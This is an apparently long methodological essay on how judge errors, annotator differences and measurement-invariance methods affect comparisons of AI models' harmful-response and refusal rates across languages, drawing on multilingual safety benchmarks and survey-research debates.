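A model's measured harmful-response rates will differ between two languages if the judge makes more mistakes in one of them, even if the prompts are perfectly translated and the model is equally cautious in both. The judge is part of the measuring instrument, so invariance has to hold for its verdicts too. Two equally harmful answers should have the same chance of being scored as harmful, whatever language they are in.

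A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful answers that it marks as harmful. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly marks as harmful. Let α (alpha) be the model's true harmful-response rate. The judge then correctly marks TPR × α of all answers as harmful. The other 1 − α are harmless, and it wrongly marks FPR × (1 − α) of all answers. Chouldechova and colleagues add the two to get the rate that a study should expect to report:

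expected rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In this invented example, the model is equally safe in both languages.

| | English | Other language |
|---|---|---|
| True harmful-response rate (α) | 10% | 10% |
| TPR | 95% | 70% |
| FPR | 2% | 10% |
| Harmful answers marked harmful, share of all answers | 9.5% | 7.0% |
| Harmless answers marked harmful, share of all answers | 1.8% | 9.0% |
| Expected rate | 11.3% | 16.0% |

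The judge misses more harmful answers in the other language, yet the reported rate of harmful answers is higher there. Harmless answers are nine times as common as harmful ones, so the false alarms outweigh the misses. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing rates, which are that the underlying quantities are comparable and that both are measured validly. This comparison fails the second condition because of the judge's errors.

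The distortion depends on how safe the model is. A model that never gave a harmful answer would score 2% in English and 10% in the other language. A model that gave harmful answers 40% of the time in both languages would score 39.2% and 34.0%. The model would look less safe in the other language if its true rate were below about 24%, and safer if it were above.

This resembles the English reversal of the Grok models, but the judge's errors would have to be very large to explain it. The configurations without reasoning scored 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali. If the true rates in both languages were equal and the English score was correct, the judge must have missed nearly half of the harmful Bengali answers, or more if it also raised false alarms. Zhang and colleagues read 300 pairs of prompts and responses from the configurations that did worst in English and found the labels correct.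 The English answers complied in detail, while their counterparts in lower-resource languages were short refusals.

### Equal accuracy is not enough

A judge can be equally accurate in two languages and still distort the comparison. Suppose that 10 of 100 answers are harmful in each language and the judge labels 95 of the 100 correctly in each. If its five errors are all missed harmful answers in one language and all false alarms in the other, it reports harmful rates of 5% and 15%.

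Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two AI systems that both have a true rate of 50%. The judge is 80% accurate on each, but the expected rates based on its labels are 46% for the first and 60% for the second, because its TPR and FPR are 76% and 16% on the first system and 90% and 30% on the second.

They also cite a real case in which two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's unusual way of behaving safely for harmful behaviour, a mistake they rarely made with other models. Judges could similarly make this mistake more often in some languages than in others if models phrase their refusals differently in each language.

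### Correcting the rate

If both error rates are known, the formula can be solved for α:

α = (rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example, this gives (11.3 − 2) / (95 − 2) = 10% for English and (16 − 10) / (70 − 10) = 10% for the other language. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges and adds a confidence interval.

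In practice, researchers have to estimate TPR and FPR from a sample of answers that people have labelled too. The correction then has a variance of about

[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)²

Here r is the reported rate, n is the number of answers that only the judge scored, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful answers that people checked. The correction is unstable when m₀ and m₁ are small. A weak judge makes this worse, because the formula divides by the square of TPR − FPR, which is then small.

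Suppose 10% of answers are truly harmful, the judge scores 3,000 answers in each language, and people check another 100, chosen at random. Only about ten of those 100 will be harmful, so TPR is estimated from about ten answers. The table compares three ways of estimating the true rate of 10%.

| Standard error, in percentage points | English | Other language |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels for the 100 answers, without the judge | 3.0 | 3.0 |
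| Judge's rate, corrected with the formula | 1.7 | 5.4 |
| Human labels adjusted with the judge's scores | 1.5 | 2.6 |

In English, the judge is accurate enough that the corrected rate is a better estimate than the human labels alone would give. In the other language, the corrected rate has a 95% interval from about 0% to 21%, and the researchers would do better to ignore the judge and count the harmful answers among the 100 checked by humans. With 1,000 checked answers, the standard error of the corrected rate would fall to 2.0 points, but the standard error from the human labels alone would be only 0.9 points.

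The last row uses prediction-powered inference, which starts from the harmful share among the 100 human-labeled answers and adjusts it according to how the judge's scores on those answers differ from its scores on the other 3,000. This method makes better use of a weak judge, but Lee and colleagues show that it can be biased if the human-labeled answers are not typical of the rest. The Rogan-Gladen correction avoids that bias, provided the judge's error rates depend only on whether an answer is truly harmful.

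Annotators are easy to find in English, so researchers may estimate the error rates there and use them for every language. In the example, this would change the other language's 16% to (16 − 2) / (95 − 2) = 15.1% and English's 11.3% to 10%, which would widen the false gap from 4.7 points to 5.1.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examined the same shortcut across AI models instead of languages, using judges that marked exam answers as right or wrong. On biology questions, the two judges had a TPR − FPR of 0.09 and 0.18 for one model's answers, but 0.38 and 0.53 for the other's. Sharing error rates between the models could give a confident result that favoured the wrong one. Fiedler recommends estimating TPR − FPR separately for each model before sharing a correction, and the same check would make sense for each language.

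### A judge and human annotators in ten languages

Vij and colleagues describe a joint testing exercise that compared a model judge with human annotators in ten languages. Singapore's AI safety institute led it, with government bodies from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, on privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and jailbreaks. A third model, acting as the judge, and the annotators decided whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal.

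| Language | Disagreement between judge and annotators |
|---|---|
| English, Cantonese, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

These rates are large compared with the differences in safety that the exercise was meant to measure. According to the human labels, the share of acceptable answers in every language was within about 10 to 15% of the English result.

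Disagreement rates don't follow the amount of text available in each language, since Japanese has the highest rate and Kiswahili one of the lowest. The rates aren't fully comparable, though, because the Cantonese and Farsi tests left out jailbreak prompts, which caused the most disagreement in every non-English language that included them. Some languages also had only one annotator, so a strict or lenient person could change their rates.

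The rates also don't show what the disagreement was about. In French, the judge and the annotators disagreed about acceptability for 3% of the answers, but about refusals for 8% of the cases from two of the three prompt sets. For French, this judge would therefore probably measure the harmful-response rate more accurately than the refusal rate.

The Japanese team published full counts for one prompt set, which make it possible to calculate the judge's error rates.

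| 400 Japanese answers from each model | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable according to the annotators | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, marked unacceptable by the judge | 41 (51%) | 11 (37%) |
| Acceptable answers that the judge marked unacceptable | 0 of 319 | 0 of 370 |
| Agreement on acceptability | 90% | 95% |
| Refusals according to the annotators | 152 | 224 |
| Of these, recognised by the judge | 67 (44%) | 150 (67%) |

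The judge would have reported 10.3% unacceptable answers for the first model, about half the annotators' 20.3%. For the second, it would have reported 2.8% instead of 7.5%. Agreement of 90% and 95% sounds reassuring, but the judge missed half or more of the answers that the test was meant to find. (It caught a larger share for the first model, though with only 30 unacceptable answers from the second, chance could explain that difference.)

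The judge raised no false alarms on 689 acceptable answers, which is suspicious. The annotators could see its verdicts and may have been reluctant to overrule an "unacceptable". If so, the true disagreement is even higher. The Japanese team recommends hiding the verdicts from annotators in future exercises.

### Refusals that don't begin with "I can't"

Refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to be indirect, which Vij and colleagues attribute to politeness in those cultures. Farsi answers often explained the problem before declining, or offered a legal alternative without saying no. The judge recognised a Farsi refusal only if it came at the beginning of the answer.

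In Kiswahili, by contrast, the judge marked many more answers as refusals overall than the annotators did. It would therefore understate the refusal rate in Farsi and Japanese and overstate it in Kiswahili. A comparison of refusal rates between these languages would partly reflect how well the judge recognises each style of refusal.

Part of the problem is that the definition of a refusal is unsettled. The annotation guidelines count only outright refusals, such as "sorry, I cannot help with that", while the Farsi chapter argues that refusals take different forms in different languages and need language-specific guidelines. Until researchers decide whether an indirect refusal counts, they cannot tell whether the judge is wrong to miss one.

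Across the exercise, the judge and annotators most often disagreed about answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful details. One prompt asked how to launch an advertising campaign using an unauthorized deepfake of a brand's spokesperson. Both models refused in English, but in Telugu one gave step-by-step instructions followed by a short section on ethics, and the judge accepted the answer because of that section. If models give such mixed answers more often in some languages, the judge will miss more harm in those languages, even if it reads every language equally well.

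Human labels can also differ between languages. In one case, the annotators saw similar answers in English and French about disabling copyright enforcement, but only the English annotator thought the details too vague to act on. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another, and some changed their minds on a second reading. Correcting the judge with human labels makes rates comparable only if annotators apply the same standard across languages.

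### Agreement by language in other studies

Zhang and colleagues had two evaluators score 300 answers, 30 in each language, and compared their verdicts with those of GPT-5.2. They report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

| Language | Average kappa between the evaluators and GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|
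| Arabic, Korean, Swahili | 1.00 |
| English | 0.96 |
| Vietnamese | 0.88 |
| Italian | 0.82 |
| Thai | 0.80 |
| Javanese | 0.74 |
| Bengali, Chinese | 0.73 |

These figures don't suggest that the judge works best in English, but 30 answers are too few to rank languages. If the judge marks three of 30 answers as harmful and the evaluator marks the same three and one more, that one disagreement lowers kappa from 1 to 0.84. A second would lower it to 0.71.

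Native speakers evaluated the answers in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, while evaluators used Google Translate for the other languages. The three languages evaluated by native speakers are all in the lower half of the table. This could be chance, or native speakers may have noticed things that machine translation hides. The perfect agreement in Swahili is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because those answers were evaluated with Google Translate.

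Zhang and colleagues also compared GPT-5.2's judgments with those of Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 9,450 answers, about 945 per language. Agreement among the three judges, measured by a multi-rater kappa, was 0.80 in Korean, 0.78 in English, 0.68 in Bengali and 0.66 in Javanese. These estimates are far more precise, but they can't reveal mistakes that all three judges share.

The judges disagreed more about the prompts that seemed to change most between languages. A pair of judges gave conflicting verdicts 17.7% of the time on the 100 prompt-language pairs with the largest prompt-specific shifts (τ) in either direction, compared with 9.8% on the rest. Across all prompt-language pairs, the correlation between the size of the shift and disagreement was only about 0.10. Judge errors therefore probably contribute to some of the extreme shifts but explain little of the general pattern.

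Replacing the judge changed the overall rates moderately. With Claude as the judge, the rate rose from 28.8% to 32.7% for one Grok configuration and from 6.6% to 9.7% for one GPT-4o mini configuration. These rates combine all ten languages, so they don't show whether the gaps between languages depend on the judge.

Agreement between model judges and people varies across other safety studies. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), kappa was 0.84 in Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 in Marathi. In *IndicSafe* (2026), which covers South Asian languages, GPT-4o's kappa averaged only 0.63 across languages on a sample of 3,000 answers. The tasks differed, though, because the judge in *IndicSafeEval* chose between safe and unsafe, while the judge in *IndicSafe* also had to distinguish refusals and ambiguous answers.

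Agreement between people and model judges can be much lower on tasks unrelated to safety. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews a study in which agreement averaged 0.49 when they chose the better of two answers and 0.31 when they rated answers singly. Agreement on single ratings was particularly low in Bengali and Odia. Safe-or-unsafe verdicts on blunt requests are probably easier than general ratings of quality, so these figures may understate agreement on refusal benchmarks.

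Similar totals can also hide disagreement. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) had GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 score the same MultiJail answers from a small Llama model. They marked 9 and 8 answers as unsafe in English, 34 and 49 in Korean, and 129 and 133 in Swahili. The judges may have marked different Swahili answers as unsafe despite the close totals, and they disagreed about how many were invalid (94 against 71).

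### Giving the judge the same answers in every language

Researchers can test the judge separately from the models by giving it the same answers in every language. Suppose people have agreed that 200 English answers are harmless and 100 are harmful, and translators have put all 300 into another language. With the error rates from the first example, the judge would wrongly mark about 4 of the harmless answers as harmful in English and 20 in the other language. It would catch about 95 of the harmful ones in English and 70 in the other language. Because the answers are fixed, no model's caution can affect the result, so the test can detect a judge that is harsher on a whole language. Such a judge is one source of the uniform shift that the models' answers alone can't reveal.

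The design resembles the anchoring vignettes that the political scientist Gary King and colleagues introduced for surveys in 2004. They asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in government, then had them rate fictional people in short stories on the same question. Chinese respondents reported more say than Mexicans did, but they also rated the people in the stories more generously. Adjusting for this reversed the order.

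Vignettes depend on two assumptions. The first, response consistency, is that people use the scale in the same way for the stories as for themselves. For a judge, this means that it applies the same standard to the translated test answers as to the answers that models actually give in that language. The second, vignette equivalence, is that everyone understands a story as describing the same level of the same attribute. For a judge, this means that translation does not change how harmful each answer is.

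In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) used Google Translate to translate requests and answers from English into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi, then had six model judges score every version. They measured each judge's agreement with itself across the six languages using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

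| Agreement across languages, range over judges | 56 answers on violence, crime and similar topics | 300 answers on regulated advice and automated decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer a refusal? | 0.86 to 0.99 | 0.00 to 0.86 |
| Is the answer safe? | 0.37 to 0.80 | 0.09 to 0.58 |

The judges were much more consistent about whether blunt requests were refused than about whether advice, for example on finance, was safe. The alpha values for advice are low partly because the verdicts rarely varied. One judge's verdicts on refusals matched 99.9% of the time, but its alpha was 0.00 because it found almost no refusals.

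GPT-4o mini gave every advice answer the same safety verdict in every language, so its verdicts were perfectly consistent but uninformative. A judge that marks everything as safe would pass any test of invariance. The test answers therefore need human labels, which this study lacked, and enough harmful examples to estimate the true positive rate (TPR).

The translations must also be good, or translation errors will look like judge errors. But if models generate new answers in each language instead, it again becomes hard to tell judge errors from real differences in the answers. In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, Chung and Freienthal (2026) had six models write customer-service dialogues in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian under identical settings. Between some of the languages, the judge's coherence rankings of the models were almost unrelated. Chung and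 Freienthal attribute this mainly to the judge, but acknowledge that the dialogues may have differed in quality. They also found that translating the judge's instructions into Estonian hardly changed its scores, so English instructions were probably not the cause.

Response consistency is the harder assumption to meet. English refusals usually open with "I can't help with that", and a faithful Farsi translation opens the same way. The judge in the joint exercise could have recognised every such translation and still missed the refusals that models write in Farsi, which come later in the answer. The test set should therefore include answers that models originally wrote in each language, including indirect refusals and warnings followed by instructions. Translators can put these answers into English for comparison. If the judge recognises an indirect refusal in English but misses it in Farsi,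 the language is the likely cause. If it misses both versions, the indirect form is more likely the problem, and it will affect every language in which models refuse that way.

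## What to do when invariance fails, and whether it is needed

Invariance tests of a multilingual benchmark nearly always flag some prompts. An analyst can drop them, keep them with separate parameters for each language, or fit a statistical model that tolerates some differences between languages. Some methodologists argue that researchers can compare groups without invariance.

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. In English, a model answers each of ten prompts harmfully 5% of the time. In Swahili, its log-odds of a safe answer are 0.2 lower on seven prompts and 1.4 lower on the other three, which ask for help with mobile-money fraud. All prompts have a discrimination of 1.

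| Prompts | Harmful in English | Harmful in Swahili | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven general prompts | 5.0% | 6.0% | 1.0 |
| Three fraud prompts | 5.0% | 17.6% | 12.6 |
| All ten | 5.0% | 9.5% | 4.5 |

### Dropping the flagged prompts

A DIF test with enough data would flag the fraud prompts, and removing them shrinks the gap from 4.5 points to 1.0. The smaller gap is the better estimate if the translator made the fraud prompts sound like questions to a bank's help desk. But the translation may be fine, and the model may often fail to recognise mobile-money fraud in Swahili. In that case, the analyst has removed the prompts that test for the harm Swahili speakers are least protected from, and reports that the two languages are almost equally safe.

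Dropping flagged prompts assumes that they are faulty and the rest are sound, but the test statistics can't confirm either assumption. *A Causal Framework for the Comparability of Latent Variables* (2024) similarly criticizes the standard multi-group tests for not explaining why invariance fails. Few of the most extreme shifts in MultiJail came from severe mistranslations, so deleting every prompt with such a shift would discard far more good translations than bad ones.

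Some researchers drop items that differ across groups. *Strong-ties and weak-ties rationalities*, a study of kinship and thinking styles in four societies, removed eight items that differed in at least two of them. In the remaining scales, 3% to 12.5% of parameters were non-invariant, which met the study's limit of 25%. This is weak evidence that the scales are comparable, because removing the items that fail a test makes the others more likely to pass it.

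The flags can also change from one sample to the next. Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, tested questions about trust using data from the same 12 countries in every round of the European Social Survey. A few flags recurred, such as the one for trust in the legal system in Finland, but many others appeared in only some rounds.

A safety study should therefore report the comparison both with and without the flagged prompts, and list those prompts by type of harm. In the example, readers would see gaps of 4.5 and 1.0 points and learn that the fraud prompts account for the difference. If a Swahili speaker finds a real translation error, researchers can correct the prompt and run it again. This is easy with AI models, whereas a survey team can seldom go back to its respondents.

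### Partial invariance

Byrne, Shavelson and Muthén proposed a less drastic remedy in 1989. The analyst keeps every item but lets the flagged ones have their own loadings or intercepts in the groups where they differ. In the example, the three fraud prompts get separate Swahili difficulties, and the seven general prompts put the two languages on one scale. The estimated loss of caution in Swahili is 0.2, the same as after dropping the fraud prompts. The fraud prompts still help rank the models by caution in Swahili but no longer affect the comparison with English.

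The prompts that keep equal parameters serve as anchors, so the method works only if they really are invariant. *Exploring the Accuracy and Consistency of a School Readiness Assessment Tool* repeats a convention that requires at least two anchors for each trait. Two is very few, because bias in either one would distort the estimate for the whole language.

With more than two groups, each comparison can depend on different items. Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2023), two of the critics Bratt discusses, describe a survey in which one set of questions links Poland to Germany and another links Poland to Austria. In a safety test, an analyst might free the fraud prompts in Swahili and the weapons prompts in Korean. The Swahili result would then leave out fraud and the Korean result weapons, so a table ranking the two languages would compare different things.

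### Alignment

Asparouhov and Muthén introduced alignment in 2014, partly because freeing parameters one by one becomes unmanageable with dozens of groups. The method starts from the configural model, with the trait's average set to 0 and its standard deviation to 1 in every group. It then looks for more informative averages and standard deviations. Changing them rescales the item parameters but leaves the model's predictions, and so its fit, exactly as they were:

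λ_ig = λ⁰_ig / s_g

ν_ig = ν⁰_ig − m_g × λ⁰_ig / s_g

Here λ⁰ and ν⁰ are the loading and intercept of item i in group g under the configural model, and m and s are the trial values for the group's trait average and standard deviation. Alignment chooses the values of m and s that make this loss as small as possible:

F = Σ w_gh × [f(λ_ig − λ_ih) + f(ν_ig − ν_ih)]

f(x) = (x² + ε)^¼

The sum runs over all items and all pairs of groups g and h. The weight w, the square root of the product of the two sample sizes, gives larger groups more influence. A small constant ε (epsilon), such as 0.01, keeps the function smooth at zero.

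The loss adds up roughly the square root of each item's difference between groups. One difference of 1 adds about 1 to the loss, while four differences of 0.25 add about 2 in total. Alignment therefore tends to produce a solution in which a few items differ a lot and the rest hardly at all.

In the example, the model appears 0.2 less cautious in Swahili on the seven general prompts and 1.4 less cautious on the three fraud prompts, which averages to 0.56 over all ten. With ε = 0.01 and equal loadings, the intercept part of the loss is 5.5 at an assumed difference of 0.2, 7.0 at 0.56 and 8.6 at 1.4. The minimum is at about 0.21, so alignment treats the fraud prompts as outliers. With squared differences, the minimum would be at the average of 0.56.

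Alignment needs no list of anchors, but it assumes that most items are nearly invariant. Asparouhov and Muthén first suggested that comparisons are usually safe with up to 20% non-invariant parameters, and later accepted higher shares. In Dhar and colleagues' arithmetic problems, about 36% of the items differed from English in an average language, which exceeds both the original 20% limit and the 25% rule. These shares depend on sample size, though, because alignment uses significance tests to label parameters as non-invariant.

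Gordon, Wang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Identifying and Minimizing Measurement Invariance among Intersectional Groups* how to apply alignment to items with several answer categories. With this version, researchers could analyze a judge's 1-to-5 scores, such as those GPT-5.2 gave for MultiJail, without first reducing them to safe and unsafe.

### Many small differences

Approximate Bayesian invariance instead assumes that every item differs a little between groups. The analyst gives each difference a normal prior centred on zero. With a prior variance of 0.01 (a standard deviation of 0.1), for example, the analyst expects 95% of the differences to lie between about −0.2 and 0.2. The differences have to be roughly symmetric so that they cancel out over the whole test.

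| Method | Estimated loss of caution in Swahili | Treatment of the fraud prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping flagged prompts | 0.20 | Excluded |
| Partial invariance | 0.20 | Kept, but with no influence on the comparison |
| Alignment | 0.21 | Treated as outliers |
| Approximate Bayesian invariance | About 0.56 | Counted like the others |
| No correction, simple average | 0.56 | Counted like the others |

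Depending on the method, the same answers can give a loss of 0.2 or nearly three times that. Robitzsch and Lüdtke conclude that analysts who choose a method also choose what "the difference between the groups" means. Simulations can't show which method is right, because whoever writes the simulation decides beforehand whether the differences are few and large or many and small.

In their experience with long ability tests, the differences are usually symmetric and close to normal. The estimates for MultiJail lie in between. If the shifts were normally distributed, the largest quarter would average about 1.8 times the size of the next quarter, but in Zhang and colleagues' data it averages three times the size. Their horseshoe prior favours this pattern, however, so the true shifts may be closer to normal than the estimates are.

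### Non-invariance from arithmetic

Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021) argue in *Non-invariance?* that much of the non-invariance in international surveys is an artefact of scales with a fixed top and bottom. If nearly everyone in a country chooses the highest answer to an item, the answers barely vary. The item then correlates weakly with the others and has a low loading, even if people in that country understand it in the same way as everyone else. A questionnaire could therefore fail invariance tests because it found large differences between countries.

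Safety scores can easily show the same problem. A linear factor model estimates a loading from how steeply the chance of a safe answer rises with the trait. Under the two-parameter model, that slope is a × P × (1 − P), where a is the prompt's discrimination and P is the chance of a safe answer. If a prompt has the same discrimination and difficulty in both languages, but models answer it safely 98% of the time in English and 82% in Swahili, the slopes are 0.020a and 0.148a. An analyst would find a loading more than seven times as large in Swahili.

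In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022) reply that factor models for ordered categories already deal with this artefact. Their reply is convincing for refusals, because the two-parameter model includes the curve. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2022) respond in *Against the Mainstream*, where they maintain that the artefact undermines the standard markers of non-invariance and particularly criticize the mainstream version of the method.

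Part of the worry also applies to DIF tests that match models on their total score. Near the ceiling, one more safe answer reflects a larger difference in the trait than it does in the middle of the scale. If models score close to the ceiling in only one language, a logistic regression on the total score can show non-uniform DIF where there is none. Some of the non-uniform DIF in MultiJail could have arisen this way.

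### Evidence from outside the test

Welzel and his colleagues would judge a measure by what it predicts. In a reply that Rudnev (2016) published as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel complains that scholars reject scales for lack of "internal coherence" even when the scales are strongly linked to the things they should be related to. On this view, a score that predicts what theory says it should must be measuring something real.

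Meuleman and colleagues answer that this kind of validation already assumes that the scores are comparable. Suppose measured harmful-response rates are higher in languages with less text on the web. A researcher who expects safety training to transfer poorly to those languages would take the correlation as support for the measure. But a judge that raises more false alarms in those languages would produce the same correlation even if the models were equally cautious everywhere. Outside evidence helps only if it doesn't have the same bias, for example if other translators and native-speaking annotators produced it.

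The critics also question whether a score must reflect an underlying trait. Factor analysis assumes that a trait causes the answers, so the items should correlate. Bratt contrasts this with a survey of alcohol consumption, which can add up units of beer and wine even if beer drinkers don't drink wine. Welzel and colleagues regard their measures of values as indexes of this kind. A harmful-response rate could be one too, counting harmful responses about copyright and weapons whether or not the two correlate.

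Treating HarmBench as an index would remove the worry about how many traits it measures, but the mix of prompts would then define what the index means. Adding 50 theft prompts would change what the index counts, whereas adding them to a reflective test (one in which a trait causes the answers) should mainly make the test more precise. Meuleman and colleagues object that Welzel and colleagues give too little theoretical justification for treating values as an index and ignore the difficulty of validating one. Most safety benchmarks also lack a justification for their mix of prompts, since few explain why theft should make up one share and fraud another.

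### Country averages with and without corrections

Whether corrections make much difference can partly be tested with data. Bratt compared simple averages of trust questions with alignment-based scores, using data from 546,954 respondents across 39 countries and 11 survey rounds. Scalar invariance across countries failed, yet the two sets of country scores correlated at 0.994 or more for trust in other people and at 0.983 or more for trust in political institutions. Simple averages could therefore have been used to rank countries by trust.

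The agreement was sometimes much worse for changes in political trust within a single country. The correlation over time was 0.904 in the United Kingdom but only 0.786 in Belgium. Trust probably differs more between countries than it changes within one, and bias matters more when the real differences are smaller. The average loss of caution outside English in MultiJail, 0.26, is also small, so a modest bias common to most prompts could cancel or double it.

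The simple averages also looked more certain than they should have. In the first survey round, the confidence intervals of different countries overlapped 5.8% of the time for the simple averages of political trust and 9.8% for the alignment-based scores.

Bratt's data provide a natural test of the opposite claim, that invariance is enough to make scores comparable. During the pandemic, nine of 31 countries replaced face-to-face interviews with questionnaires that people filled in themselves. Reported trust fell sharply in those countries and recovered when the interviewers returned. There was no such drop in countries that kept their interviewers. People probably give more socially acceptable answers to an interviewer.

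| Non-invariant parameters, 23 countries | Round 9 | Round 10 (mixed methods) | Round 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in other people | 7.6% | 6.9% | 11.4% |
| Trust in political institutions | 27.1% | 18.3% | 23.0% |

The alignment test found less non-invariance in the round with the known problem than in the rounds before and after it. Self-completion probably lowered all the answers by similar amounts, and invariance tests can't detect such a shift. Bratt presents the result as a counterexample to Leitgöb and colleagues' claim that invariance "simply guarantees" comparability.

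### Comparing groups without invariance

Robitzsch and Lüdtke go further than Welzel and colleagues and deny that comparing groups requires invariance at all. They take scalar invariance to mean that no item is unusually easy or hard for a particular group, and they see no reason to require this. A medical treatment that helps some patients more than others still has an average effect. Likewise, a language can have an average effect on safety even if the effect varies from prompt to prompt.

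An average effect always refers to some population, though. A trial's result depends on which patients took part, and the 4.5-point gap in the example depends on three of the ten prompts being about fraud. Robitzsch and Lüdtke accept this but reply that the items are usually fixed in advance, so it doesn't matter what another selection would have shown. That is reasonable for an established questionnaire, but safety researchers usually want to know about harmful requests in general rather than 315 particular prompts.

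For that purpose, Robitzsch and Lüdtke suggest treating non-invariance as an extra source of uncertainty, which educational testers call linking error. If the prompts are a random sample, this error shrinks as the test gets longer. Shifts that produce a standard error of about 0.3 in an average over 10 prompts would produce a standard error of only 0.06 over 315 prompts. The average on a long test can therefore still be useful when many prompts fail invariance, although linking error doesn't account for a bias that most prompts share.

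They also argue that removing items can damage a test. If an item differs between groups because of the attribute being measured, the test should capture that difference. The fraud prompts are an example if the model really is weaker on fraud prompts in Swahili. Researchers should therefore have non-statistical evidence for excluding an item before they remove it.

Robitzsch and Lüdtke argue that the usual contrast between "true differences" and "measurement differences" has no clear meaning, because a researcher only sees the answers. Ten prompts in two languages give 20 estimated difficulties, but a full model would have 32 unknowns (ten prompt effects, two language effects and 20 prompt-by-language effects), so the researcher has to add assumptions. This is correct as long as the answers are the only evidence. But a Bengali speaker can see that a question about warming a car is not a request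 to hot-wire one, whatever the scores are. Robitzsch and Lüdtke also insist on sound translation, and say that invariance tests can't replace it.

Funder and Gardiner (2024) object mainly to requiring studies to pass invariance tests. As Bratt quotes them, they find the "prohibitionist tone" of the debate unscientific and discouraging. They fear that researchers who collect data in several countries will fare worse than those who collect it only on their own campus and are never asked about invariance. *The mismeasure of culture* adds that invariance standards grew out of concerns about fairness to individuals in high-stakes tests and are rarely appropriate for comparative research in psychology.

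By contrast, Maassen, D'Urso and colleagues argue in *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science* that comparisons of group averages are meaningful and unbiased only if the scales are invariant. Bratt's result for Belgium supports the weaker claim that skipping the invariance analysis is sometimes harmless, but that researchers can't tell when without doing it.

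Requiring invariance before any comparison between languages would work especially badly for AI safety. Bratt warns that a strict requirement could reward researchers for collecting less data, since tests on small samples detect fewer violations. Developers could also avoid the requirement by testing only in English, which would leave speakers of other languages worse off than an imperfect comparison would.

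### A questionnaire about a made-up word

John Protzko (2022) tested whether passing an invariance test shows that two groups answered questions about the same thing. All 1,500 participants answered five questions about free will. Protzko randomly assigned 782 of them to also answer five questions about the meaning of life, and the other 718 to answer questions about "gavagai", a nonsense word. He then treated the two sets of questions as one scale given to two groups. Since the groups had answered questions about different concepts, the scale should have failed the invariance test.

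| Parameters held equal | Chi-square | Degrees of freedom | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (configural) | 272.5 | 68 | 0.983 | 0.063 |
| Loadings (metric) | 302.1 | 76 | 0.981 | 0.063 |
| Also intercepts (scalar) | 359.6 | 84 | 0.977 | 0.066 |
| Also error variances (strict) | 1,039.2 | 94 | 0.922 | 0.116 |

The scale passes by the usual limits. The CFI falls by 0.002 and then by 0.004, well within the permitted 0.01, and the RMSEA hardly changes. A researcher following common practice would then have compared how strongly people feel about the meaning of life with how strongly they feel about gavagai.

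The scale fails by other criteria. Chi-square rises by 30 at the metric step and 57 at the scalar step, where a rise of 15.5 would be significant at the 5% level. Requiring equal error variances lowers the CFI by 0.055. The scale passed partly because the CFI measures the fit of the whole model, which included five free-will questions that were the same for everyone. *Measurement Invariance Testing Works* (2024) reports severe violations in an experiment of the same design and concludes that the tests can probably detect whether two groups are being measured on the same thing.

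It also describes experiments in which the tests detected a known disturbance. In two of them, some participants watched a video explaining the rules behind a type of visual puzzle. Their scores then overstated their intelligence, and invariance failed severely. A developer who trains a model on a benchmark's published English prompts would cause a similar distortion, and there is reason to hope a sensitive test would detect it.

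Another objection is that gavagai may have meant something to respondents. About 35% guessed a meaning when asked, such as happiness or money, and others may have had a vague idea that they didn't report. If people used gavagai as a stand-in for something worth having, the two questionnaires may have had more in common than Protzko intended. But showing this would require interviews or other evidence, since the fit indices don't measure what people had in mind.

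The answers about gavagai were more coherent than those about life, with standardised loadings of 0.91 to 0.94 against 0.81 to 0.93. *A valid and reliable measure of nothing* (2020) similarly found that a scale of invented adjectives fitted a one-trait model excellently, while a scale of real adjectives for extraversion fitted poorly until the researchers modified the model. A person has no reason to answer one meaningless question differently from another, so their answers agree.

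AI models could produce the same pattern in a language they barely know. A model that can't tell a request for a weapon from a request for a forged cheque may give the same stock reply to both. Its answers would then appear to measure one trait cleanly, but that trait would be its tendency to give the stock reply. Testing the model on harmless prompts in the same language would reveal this, because it would give them the stock reply too.

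A clear failure on an invariance test is still good evidence that something differs between the groups, so the experiment doesn't show that the tests are useless. Passing by the usual cutoffs is much weaker evidence, and it can't establish that the groups share a construct.

### Rates that need no trait

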